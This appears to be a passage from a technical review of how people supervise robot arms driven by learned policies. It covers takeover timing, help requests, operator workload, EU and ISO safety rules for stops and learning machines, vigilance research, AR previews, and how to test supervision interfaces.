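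Waiting longer isn't always better. The study favored waiting in two ways. The researchers measured timing against the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, and they allowed only one intervention per tunnel, so anyone who intervened early couldn't do so again if a worse problem came up. A robot stuck in a tunnel also usually loses only time. If a gripper is heading for the rim of the pot, it is better to intervene early, as the novices did.

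To judge the waypoints, the researchers continued each simulation from the intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored. It explored more after help from intermediate or experienced participants than on its own, but help from novices made no significant difference. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help. Its real mistake there was choosing, late in the run, a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed.

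Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question, but the pattern suggests that operators should not be left to judge for themselves whether they need more training.

The experienced participants had used this simulator for one to five years, so they knew how this robot gets stuck and how often it recovers. An operator can learn the same things about a learned policy, but retraining the policy may make that knowledge out of date.

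Inexperience also affects how well people correct learned policies. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, novices corrected a real arm that scooped almonds into a bag or put a can in a cupboard. When the researchers retrained the almond policy on the novices' ordinary takeovers, its success rate fell to zero. Retraining on blended corrections improved the policy, perhaps because its share of the command smoothed out people's mistakes. Corrections by two of the researchers produced much better results. After five rounds, the almond policy succeeded in 15% of runs when retrained on their ordinary takeovers and 50% when retrained on their blended corrections. Experience may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers used virtual-reality controllers and the novices used a SpaceMouse.

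### Robots that ask for help

If people are slow to notice problems or step in too soon, the robot could ask for help instead. Most of the 27 participants in the tunnel experiment preferred this. *Assistron* (2026) describes an arm that asks for help at a fixed point in the task. A vision-language-action model moves the arm towards an object, and just before delicate contact begins, the software suspends the model's control of the gripper and hands over to the user's joystick. This spares the user the easy part of the work, but they have to step in even when the policy would have managed by itself.

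*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, software trained on earlier simulated missions decided when to ask, based on whether the robot was likely to recover alone and whether help was likely to be useful. Only this decision was learned; the robot again followed planning software.

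| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from request to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule interrupted people about every 35 seconds and the learned one about every 56 seconds, but workload was highest when the robot never interrupted them. Participants said that requests spared them from constantly checking the robot while they worked on the photographs, so leaving the decision to intervene entirely to operators also adds to their work. The difference in recovery time was just short of statistical significance, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions.

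With learned requests, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other sessions, but more than a third of those requests still led to no useful help. Training rewarded newly explored ground and penalised requests that brought none, so the robot may not ask for help when it is stuck if the software predicts that the operator can't provide any. That avoids an interruption in a tunnel, but an operator needs to know when an arm is pressing against the pot, even if all they can do is stop it. A similar rule for an arm would have to account for damage as well as progress, and would be affected by the false alarms and misses of whatever monitor detects the trouble.

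### Two robots and one operator

In all these experiments, each operator supervised one robot. Jiang, Paris and colleagues leave to future work how one person would divide their attention among several robots, but their averages allow a rough estimate for two.

With learned requests, a robot asks for help 10.7 times in 600 seconds and needs 11 seconds each time, so it needs help for a share of the session equal to

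*u* = 10.7 × 11 / 600 = 0.196.

Two such robots make 21.4 requests. About 20% of these, or 4.2, arrive while the operator is busy with the other robot. If each recovery takes exactly 11 seconds, these requests wait 5.5 seconds on average, for a total of 23 seconds per session. In general, the total wait for two robots in a session of *T* seconds is about *Tu*².

With the fixed rule, *u* is 0.397 and the robots wait for about 95 seconds. Doubling the share of time each robot needs help quadruples the waiting. The operator would also spend 79% of the session on requests instead of 39%, and a third robot would bring the total to 119%, which is more than one person can do.

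The estimate may be too high, because recovery includes time when the robot is already driving to its waypoint and the operator is free. But it could also be too low, because it leaves out the time a person needs to work out what the second robot is doing and assumes that the robots fail independently. Two arms running the same learned policy in the same room may both fail at once if the light changes.

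When several robots need help, the order in which the operator helps them can matter more than the average wait. Suppose two arms are putting carrots into pots. The left arm is hovering over the stove with an empty gripper and signals for help. At the same moment, the right arm starts moving at 25 cm a second toward the rim of its pot, 30 cm away. Helping the right arm first only leaves the left one hovering for longer, but if the operator starts with the left arm, the right one hits its pot after 1.2 seconds.

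A pause button for each arm, like the one on Mandlekar and colleagues' phone, makes this much easier. Once the operator pauses the right arm, both robots can wait safely. Software could also pause an arm whenever it signals for help, though this would cause some needless stops.

Once both arms can wait, the best order depends on how long each correction takes and what each second of delay costs. If the left arm needs 5 seconds of help, the right arm needs 20, and delay is equally costly for both, the operator should start with the left. The right arm then waits 5 seconds, whereas the other order would keep the left arm waiting for 20. If the right arm is holding up a packing line and each second of its delay costs five times as much, starting with the left costs 5 × 5 = 25 units and starting with the right costs 20 × 1 = 20, so the operator should start with the right. In general, the operator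 should start with the robot that has the highest cost per second of delay divided by the seconds of help it needs. If the left arm's request arrived first, an interface that listed requests in order of arrival would put that arm first in both cases.

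## What do safety standards and law require of the interface?

Standards and law require an emergency stop that works at all times, whether a person, a program or a learned policy is moving the arm. They don't require a headset, or an alarm when the policy is merely failing at its task. It is less clear whether they require a preview, because a European Union rule that applies from 20 January 2027 requires some learning machines to communicate what they are about to do.

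### Stops, enabling switches and slow motion

The international standards body ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program (ISO, 2025). The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly follow it to show that they comply with the law. It applies to workplaces that are closed to the public, including laboratories and warehouses, but not to robots in homes.

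Part 1 sets requirements for the emergency stop, the enabling switch, speed limits and a single point of control. They matter most in manual mode, when someone may be standing next to the arm with a pendant. In this mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds the three-position enabling switch, and normally at no more than 250 mm a second. At that speed, it travels about 13 cm in the 0.53 seconds that surprised participants needed in the 1984 Japanese experiment, compared with 53 cm at a metre a second.

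A single point of control means that while the operator moves the arm from the pendant, nobody can start it from anywhere else. A learned policy often runs on a separate computer that sends commands over a network, so that computer should also be unable to move the arm then. The operator changes modes with a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the 2025 edition also accepts alternatives such as access codes.

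The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), similarly requires an emergency stop on most machines. The operator must be able to see the stop clearly and reach it quickly, and it must work in every mode. Once pressed, it must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Stopping must not create new dangers. For example, if cutting the power would make the gripper drop a pot of hot water, the design needs a gripper that holds on without power.

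The operator also needs an ordinary stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now calls for a safety function for this stop too. A pause button that only signals the policy's software to stop sending commands would probably not be enough, because it depends on that software working properly.

### Why a display or a learned monitor cannot replace them

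The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to remove a hazard or reduce it through design, then to add protective measures, and only then to inform users about the remaining risk. An overlay that marks the danger zone in red counts as information, so it can help with the remaining risk but can't replace a guard, a force limit or a stop. The emergency stop must be a backup for other protection, so relying only on the operator to press it is not an acceptable safety design.

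A runtime monitor that stops the arm automatically is a protective measure, but current monitors are far from reliable enough. ISO 13849-1, which ISO 10218-2 relies on, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The monitor ReAP missed 15% of π₀'s failures. If a policy fails once an hour, a monitor with that miss rate misses 0.15 failures an hour. Even if only one miss in a thousand endangered a person, that would be 0.00015 dangerous misses an hour, 150 times the limit.

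This comparison is rough because the standard mainly covers faults in electronics and software, not wrong outputs from a network that is working as designed. But the gap is too large for this difference to matter much.

EU law allows machine learning in safety functions, but it lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that need a stricter assessment involving an independent body. A manufacturer could therefore use a learned monitor to protect people if the monitor passed that assessment. Adding the same monitor on top of a conventional stop is much easier, because the stop keeps the arm safe when the monitor is wrong.

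### Wireless controls and tablets

A wireless emergency stop does not work if the connection is down when the operator presses the button. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that a lost or faulty wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if they don't receive a confirming signal within a set time.

The Regulation doesn't specify how long that time should be. An arm moving at 25 cm a second travels 5 cm before it starts braking if it waits 0.2 seconds to react to a lost signal, and 25 cm if it waits one second. A very short limit is safer, but the arm would stop at every brief network delay, and operators would soon look for a way to switch the limit off.

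A button drawn on a tablet's screen also can't stay pressed in, and it may disappear if the app crashes. The screen can't act as a three-position switch either, because it doesn't reliably distinguish a firm hold from a panicked squeeze. A tablet can replace the pendant's display and programming menus, but the operator would still need a physical stop and enabling switch. The trade publication The Robot Report writes that robots of both classes in the new ISO standard need hardwired emergency-stop buttons. It describes teach pendants as usually connected by cable.

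### EU rules for machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation sets several requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, but it doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A policy that the manufacturer retrains on the operator's corrections probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a policy trained before the sale and never changed afterwards does.

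The control system of such a machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. A designer can enforce the movement space with ordinary software limits that the policy cannot change. The task is harder to enforce, because an arm can put the carrot in the wrong pot without leaving its permitted space. The machine must also be correctable at all times to keep it safe, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning. Retraining can therefore change how the arm grasps a carrot, but it must not raise the arm's force limit.

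The machine must also, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A preview like PHIL's uses two coloured trails to show where the gripper will go over the next half second or so, but it doesn't show what the policy is trying to achieve. A model that writes its next subtask in words would come closer to explaining why, if the words determine what the arm does. The rule doesn't prescribe any particular display, and "where relevant" gives manufacturers a lot of discretion.

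The same part of the Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce stress and fatigue, taking into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Watching an arm for an hour in case it misses a grasp is this kind of monitoring, so the principle is hard to follow for anyone who sells a learned policy with a human supervisor. The manufacturer can't just rely on the operator to be careful. Requests for help, automatic pauses or shorter shifts would fit the principle better than constant watching.

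### Supervising a mobile robot

The European Union has much more detailed rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that carries parts around a factory. Where relevant, these machines need a supervisory function that lets a person check on them remotely from time to time.

The information sent to the supervisor must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, how it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require action, including ones that are about to happen. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is off.

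Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, people helped a robot by choosing a waypoint for it to drive to. Choosing a waypoint goes beyond these orders unless the waypoint is a safe place to stop. A manufacturer who wanted to offer such help in the EU would probably have to treat it as remote control, which has separate requirements.

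The rules are demanding in requiring a complete view and an alert for every impending danger. No monitor described so far would provide such alerts for all the ways a learned policy can fail. But the rules cover only mobile machines, so they don't apply to an arm bolted to a table.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight more generally, and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

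Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but knowing about the tendency doesn't reliably prevent it.

Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of its requirements don't apply. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 14.

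| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the added AI requirements to apply |

For up to a year and a half, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning machines, but they may not have to follow any equivalent of Article 14.

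Even after 2028, many robot arms may not need to meet the added requirements, because those requirements cover only high-risk AI. AI used as a component of a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation's list of such categories does not include ordinary industrial arms. If a conventional safety system protects people and the learned policy only performs a task such as moving carrots, the policy may well not count as high-risk.

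It isn't entirely clear which AI systems count as safety components. Under the Digital Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or user assistance doesn't perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers people or property, and a policy that swings a heavy pot across a table could qualify. The provider's stated purpose matters too. A monitor sold to prevent injuries would be a safety component, while a nearly identical one sold to help operators collect training data might not have to meet the requirements.

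### American rules

The United States has no comparable law on overseeing AI in machines. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, so employers must follow its general rules on guarding machines and controlling hazardous energy, and meet their general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. Robot makers and users also have a voluntary national standard, R15.06, which ANSI says was updated in 2025 for the first time in over a decade. A version of the carrot set-up with no preview or runtime monitor could comply with all of these if guards, force limits and stops kept people safe.

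### An arm, a learned policy and a headset

Suppose a company sells the carrot set-up in the EU after 20 January 2027. The policy learns from corrections, and the operator stands near the arm with a headset and a trigger like PHIL's. (A research prototype could be exempt, because the Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for research and temporarily used in laboratories.)

| Part of the interface | Status |
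|---|---|
| Emergency stop and ordinary stop | Mandatory |
| Limits on the arm's task and movement space | Mandatory for a self-evolving policy |
| Communicating planned actions | Mandatory for a self-evolving policy where relevant |
| Coloured trails in a headset | Design choice; one way to communicate planned actions |
| Warning before the arm starts | Mandatory if the operator can't check that the area is clear and the system doesn't prevent starting |
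| Alarm for a missed grasp | Design choice if nobody is in danger |
| Takeover trigger | Design choice, but it must meet the rules for controls |

The headset makes the start-up warning more important. The operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, which is harder with a narrow field of view and graphics in front of the table. If the operator can't do this, the control system must detect people there and prevent the machine from starting. If neither is possible, the machine must give a sound or light signal before it starts, early enough for people to get away or stop it. A signal that appears only in the headset wouldn't help a colleague who isn't wearing one.

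Information in the headset must also be easy to understand and not overload the operator. The Regulation gives no test for overload, so a manufacturer could reasonably use workload questionnaires and counts of missed events as evidence. A display that shows the path, the monitor's score, the camera's view and every recognised object at once would be hard to justify under this requirement.

The trigger is the most questionable part of the design, because an operator who lets go of it in fright returns control of the arm to the policy. The Regulation generally requires a deliberate action on a suitable control to restart a machine or to change its operating conditions significantly. It makes an exception for machines in automatic mode if the change doesn't create a hazard. The manufacturer would therefore need to show that an accidental release is harmless, for example because the arm is too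 slow and weak to injure anyone.

A simpler design would pause the arm when the operator releases the trigger and use a separate button to return control to the policy. A lost wireless connection could then also pause the arm, instead of being treated as a decision to hand over control. The extra button would take the operator a moment after each correction, but it could improve PHIL's training data. Pressing a button marked "continue" is better evidence that the operator approved of the displayed motion than releasing a trigger, which they may do because their hand is tired.

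## Which findings on robot programming carry over to learned policies?

Findings about graphics drawn in the workspace carry over best, because an operator judges depth and distance the same way whether a program or a neural network moves the arm. Findings about speed and workload carry over poorly, because they come from studies of busy people, and the supervisor of a good policy mostly waits. Findings about warnings and training fall in between. Most of these conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement, because few researchers have repeated a programming experiment with a learned policy.

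### Doing the job and watching it

A programmer gets constant feedback. They store a waypoint, run the program slowly, see the gripper stop short of the carrot and move the waypoint, so they soon find out if they have misread the overlay. A supervisor may watch twenty good runs without intervening and still not learn whether they would have noticed a bad one.

The programmer can also study the path for as long as they like, because it stays the same until somebody edits it. The policy in the carrot set-up replaces its path every half second. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a learned policy, that would mean replacing the path less often, which would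 make the robot slower to react.

A programmer can trace a collision warning to the two paths that cross, but a warning that a learned policy is failing is an estimate, and the operator may not yet be able to see a reason for it in the scene.

Programming a robot and supervising a learned policy differ most in when the operator can find an error. A programmer can find one before the robot starts work, but a supervisor can only watch a sample of the policy's behaviour beforehand. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's experiment, for example, each participant watched three runs before supervising. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.8³, or 51%, so about half of the operators would start work without having seen it fail. Once they are supervising, they may have only seconds to catch an error. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle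 failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, and that if engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

### What watching does to people

Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, but asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. She added that requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

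The claim goes back to experiments by Norman Mackworth, whose participants watched a simulated radar display for rare signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* cites a 75-year retrospective that calls this decline one of the most robust findings in attention research. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline usually begins within 15 minutes, and in as little as eight under demanding conditions.

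Operators can still be very useful as supervisors after their attention declines. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in half an hour of a monotonous task. With the same relative decline, an operator who caught 90% of failures at the start would catch about 77% after half an hour.

Vigilance research applies little to the early days of training a policy and much more to supervising a finished one, because the operator has less to do as the policy improves. Korkmaz and Bıyık's participants took over so often that they were hardly passive. But if each run takes 30 seconds, an operator sees six failures an hour when the policy succeeds 95% of the time, and only about one an hour when it succeeds 99% of the time.

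Constant reliability, like rare failures, can make people worse at monitoring automation. In the gauge-monitoring experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, people with other work to do missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated every ten minutes. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports the same pattern in 24 adults.

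Whether the constant reliability was 88% or 56% made no difference, even though the software left people seven faults to catch every ten minutes at 56% and only two at 88%. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with constant reliability improved but didn't catch up with the others.

Retraining a policy also changes its reliability, so supervisors might stay more alert while a team keeps retraining the policy than with a finished product. This is speculative, because reliability in these experiments changed every ten minutes, far more often than a team would retrain a policy.

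People who only watch an automated system can also become worse at taking over from it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and attribute it to fading skills and loss of situation awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people on a simulated control task. While the automation worked, it helped them most by carrying out the actions for them. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A learned policy also carries out the actions for the operator.

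Bainbridge described plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A robot operator who looks up from other work may have only a second or two. But they can see much of what they need to know at a glance, including the carrot, the pot and the gripper, whereas the state of a chemical plant is spread over dozens of readings and their recent history. The out-of-the-loop problem may therefore be milder with one arm and a short task, and more serious with a long task in which the right next step depends on what happened five minutes ago.

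Short periods of watching may do little harm. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation without performing significantly worse. However, each group had only six people, and ten minutes is much shorter than a shift.

Evidence from modern automation agrees with the older experiments but is weaker. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks as one way controllers' attention fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws partly on software developers' own accounts to describe how they lose touch with the code they have to review. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports overtrust among operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours. Supervisors have little reason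 to place that kind of trust in a policy that makes a mistake every ten minutes, such as dropping a carrot.

### What people ask for when they stop steering

In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance*, Krishnan, Lin and Li come closest to following the same operators from steering a robot to supervising one. Eighteen people used a hand controller and a video screen to make a remote arm fetch an object from behind a box. In direct control, they steered the arm throughout. In two intermediate modes, software helped them avoid the box and grasp the object. In supervisory control, the software planned and carried out the whole task while they watched.

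For each mode, participants chose which graphics to draw over the video. When they steered, all 18 wanted marks on the surfaces of the box they were about to hit and a cue that changed colour when the gripper was well placed to grasp. When they supervised, 15 wanted no marks on the box and 14 wanted no cue at the target. Instead, 16 wanted to see the robot's planned path, and 13 chose a short text message to show that the software was in control.

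Participants dropped the other cues because they expected the software to handle the box and the grasp by itself. That was reasonable with this robot, which located everything by printed markers and planned its path with conventional software, but it would not be with a learned policy. If the gripper is about to close beside the carrot, the path to the pot still looks fine, and only the grasping cue could show the mistake. People may therefore prefer to remove information they need when the robot goes wrong.

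The experiment can't show whether they would do better with it. Krishnan and colleagues measured how far participants moved the hand controller and how much their pupils widened, which they took as a sign of mental effort, but did not report whether anyone noticed a robot error. In direct control, arrows shortened participants' hand movements, so preference and performance agreed there. The researchers reported a significant drop in effort for only one of the intermediate modes, and the recommended graphics for that mode included thick blue bars beside the picture. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so the bars may have contributed to the measured drop.

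Preferences also changed with experience. After watching only a video, most participants wanted cues for the box and the target in supervisory control too. Most dropped those cues after trying a set recommended by five people with at least 100 hours of practice. The researchers conclude that preferences converge on those of experienced users, but participants made their final choice just after using the recommended set, so they may partly have been following advice. Designers will get different answers if they ask people what they want after a five-minute demonstration rather than after an hour of use, and neither answer shows which display helps operators catch more failures.

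### Editing a learned skill like a program

Users can inspect some learned skills before the robot moves. *ARC-LfD*, by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, describes a system that learns from demonstrations but stores the result as a chain of keyframes, each giving a range of suitable gripper positions at one stage of the task. A headset draws a virtual gripper at each stage, shading from green to grey along the route, so the user can walk around the table to inspect the skill.

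The user can then add constraints. A horizontal plane sets the gripper's minimum height, a cone limits its tilt, and a cylinder keeps it above a chosen spot. If somebody has moved the pot, the user places the cylinder over its new position and applies it to the last few keyframes. Any virtual gripper that breaks the constraint turns red. The software then relearns those keyframes and shows the new route for approval.

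To relearn a keyframe, the software draws positions at random from the old range and keeps those that satisfy the constraint. If a share *a* of the old range satisfies it, the software needs 1/*a* draws on average for each position it keeps, so it needs a thousand if only a thousandth of the range qualifies. The user can therefore move the carrot's destination without a new demonstration only if some of the original demonstrations went near the new place.

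Luebbers and colleagues tried this on three tasks: putting a block into a crate that had been turned, carrying an object over a new obstacle, and pouring into a bowl that had moved. The robot learned each skill from eight demonstrations, and an edit took about two minutes, including checking the new route. All the edits worked, but a member of the research team made them, so it's still unclear whether a newcomer would spot a bad keyframe or choose the right constraint.

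Findings on robot programming should apply almost unchanged to this kind of skill, because the user, like a programmer, looks at positions in space, corrects one and looks again. One small difference is that each virtual gripper shows only one random sample from its range, so if the robot draws new positions when it runs, its motion will differ somewhat from the preview.

The method doesn't extend to a network that turns camera images straight into motion, because such a network has no keyframes to select. Luebbers and colleagues present their system as a safer alternative to such policies, less general but more transparent. Engineers can still stop a policy from lowering the gripper below a certain height, but the limit may push the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered. They can also edit the training data. A second part of Agia's dissertation traces a policy's behaviour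 back to individual demonstrations, so that a team can remove the ones that cause problems. That resembles debugging a program, but the team has to retrain and retest the policy to see whether the change helped.

### The case for transfer and the case against

The best reason to expect findings to carry over is that many of them concern the person. A flat picture hides depth from supervisors and programmers alike, and bright graphics draw the attention of both. The vigilance findings need the same argument, because watching radar screens and fuel gauges is even less like supervising a robot at a kitchen table than programming one is. Anyone who dismisses the programming experiments because the job is different can't rely on Mackworth's study of radar watchers without explaining which parts of their job are like supervising a robot.

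The argument against carrying the findings over is that an interface helps with a particular job, and supervising a learned policy is a different job from programming a robot. Krishnan and colleagues' participants used the same arm to move the same object, yet they wanted different graphics once the robot took over. The programming experiments also measured mostly time and effort, while a supervisor's most serious error is to miss a failure. An overlay could halve the time it takes to place a waypoint without helping a supervisor notice failures.

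Each argument holds for different findings. A finding is likely to carry over if whatever caused the benefit is still present when a person supervises a policy. The table applies this test. Its last column covers only the main experiments on supervising learned policies, so a smaller study may have tested a finding marked "no".

| Finding | Mechanism | Condition for transfer | Tested on learned policies? |
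|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics in the workspace help people judge positions | The operator need not reconstruct the scene from a flat picture | The graphics line up with the robot, and the arm follows the drawn path | Partly: PHIL's previews improved retraining, but nobody counted the errors people noticed |
| AR can reduce workload compared with a screen | Less looking back and forth and less mental rotation | This effort, and not the waiting, is what tires the supervisor | No |
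| Showing an arm's next target prevents mistakes around it | People learn something they could not otherwise know | The policy keeps to the target on display | No |
| Programmers find collision warnings helpful | Software compares known paths | Warnings are accurate and leave time to act | Accuracy yes, people's responses no |
| Inspecting and editing finds errors before a run | The steps stay the same until someone changes them | The skill consists of parts that a person can inspect | On keyframe skills only, by one researcher |
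| Practice makes AR less demanding | Reading the display becomes automatic | The display keeps its meaning after retraining | No |
| Experienced supervisors wait longer and help more usefully | They know how this robot gets stuck and recovers | Failures develop slowly and retraining doesn't change them much | Partly: studies of takeover timing and of novices' corrections |

### Positions, workload and warnings

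Luebbers and colleagues cite an experiment in which drawing an arm's possible paths in AR made people faster and more accurate at spotting collisions. This finding carries over to learned policies only for questions about position. A supervisor could use such a drawing to see that the gripper is about to hit the rim of the pot, but not that the gripper is empty.

Lower workload is a good result in robot programming but may be a bad one in supervision, because a supervisor who reports less effort may have stopped checking. An overlay that lowered NASA-TLX scores in a programming tool could therefore make supervision more pleasant but less effective. Lower workload is a good sign only if the operator also catches as many failures as before.

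There is a stronger case that the findings on warnings carry over, because a supervisor needs warnings more than a programmer does. *ARMADA* (2025) says that its failure detector removes the need for continuous monitoring and lets one person help several robots. That would avoid the vigilance problem, but only for the failures the detector catches. If four robots each ran the policy that fails six times an hour, and the detector missed a tenth of the failures, 2.4 failures an hour would pass without an alarm and with nobody watching. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task, since a failure can do more harm when a robot is handling boiling water than when it is handling carrots.

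A policy can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can compensate for a problem until the problem is beyond control, and she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. If someone knocks a camera slightly out of place, a policy that retries missed grasps may keep succeeding for a while, but more slowly. A monitor that scores each run separately could record every run as a success. A display that counted retries would warn the operator earlier.

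### Training and experience

Programmers get practice as they work, but the better a learned policy works, the less practice its supervisor gets. For this reason, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Manual practice would take little extra time with the carrot arm, since the operator could do a few runs by hand and the team could use them as demonstrations. A simulator can only include failures that somebody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

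Too much drilling could also remove useful variation in how operators work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the field for treating such variation as a liability, although few of the field's solutions would work without it. For example, an operator who sets a tipped pot upright before handing back control may be doing something that no procedure mentions.

The finding that experienced supervisors wait longer has some support from learned policies. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) retrained copies of the same simulated drawer-opening policy on equal amounts of expert correction. The success rate was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Immediate takeovers probably used up some of the correction data on movements the policy could already perform. But the simulation fixed the moment of takeover in advance, so nobody had to judge when to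 intervene, and waiting had no penalty. Real operators would have to learn which failures allow them to wait.

Better requests for help may partly make up for an operator's inexperience. Before their outdoor experiment, Jiang, Paris and colleagues tested their learned requests in simulation, using software that imitated the waypoints of novices and experts from the tunnel experiment.

| Area explored in simulation (m²) | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
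|---|---|---|
| Novice-like help | 190 | 217 |
| Expert-like help | 199 | 232 |

Novice-like help at the learned moments led to better results than expert-like help at the moments chosen by the fixed rule. A similar approach might work for a robot arm if a monitor could detect when the policy was failing and predict whether a person could help it recover. Unlike real helpers, though, the simulated ones answered every request immediately.

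## How can a supervision interface be tested?

Researchers can test a supervision interface by showing people recorded runs of a real policy, a few of which fail, and counting the failures they miss and the successful runs they stop. If each person sees ten failures, about 23 people per condition would be enough to detect the effect of a warning that cuts the share of missed failures from 30% to 15%. An ordinary laboratory could run this experiment, but none of the studies described so far did so with a learned policy.

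### What to avoid

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, came fairly close to testing a supervision interface of this kind, though with a conventional robot. They asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 arm motions would hit the blocks on a table. People judged 76% of the motions correctly when a headset drew the planned motion over the real scene, 66% when a monitor showed it, and 60% with no display. In the no-display condition, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

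Counting right and wrong judgements avoids the most common fault in this field, collecting opinions instead of errors. For example, most of the students who tested the red collision sphere liked it, but nobody found out whether it prevented collisions.

However, headset users saw the real blocks, while monitor users saw a 3D scan from a single depth camera, so a poor scan may explain part of the ten-point gap. The condition with no display also differed from the others in more than the display. Everyone did it first, when they had the least practice, and it was the only one in which the arm moved. PHIL's main comparison had a similar problem, because the preview and the training method changed together.

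### Four conditions and one set of recordings

Suppose a team wants to know whether an overlay and a warning help people supervise the carrot task. It randomly assigns participants to four groups. Two groups see the policy's predicted path on a screen beside the arm, and two see it drawn over the arm. In each pair, only one group gets warnings from a runtime monitor.

Both displays have to show the same path, update it at the same moment, and give the warning in the same wording and colour. If the overlay requires a headset, the screen groups should wear it too, as the phone users did in the Duke experiment.

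The warnings should be the monitor's real output on these recordings, including its false alarms and misses, because a test with perfect alarms would reveal little about how operators would respond to any existing monitor. If ReAP performed as it did with π₀, a participant who watched 200 runs, ten of them failures, would get eight or nine true alarms and about six false ones.

The team shuffles the runs for each participant. Participants know that some runs may fail, but not how many or when. The person who scores the interventions shouldn't know which group a participant was in.

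The team first collects the failures by letting the policy run unattended, as Jiang, Paris and colleagues did with their four-legged robot to find out where it had trouble. If a policy fails in 5% of runs and each run takes 30 seconds, collecting 40 failures takes about 800 runs, or nearly seven hours plus the time to reset the table.

### What to count

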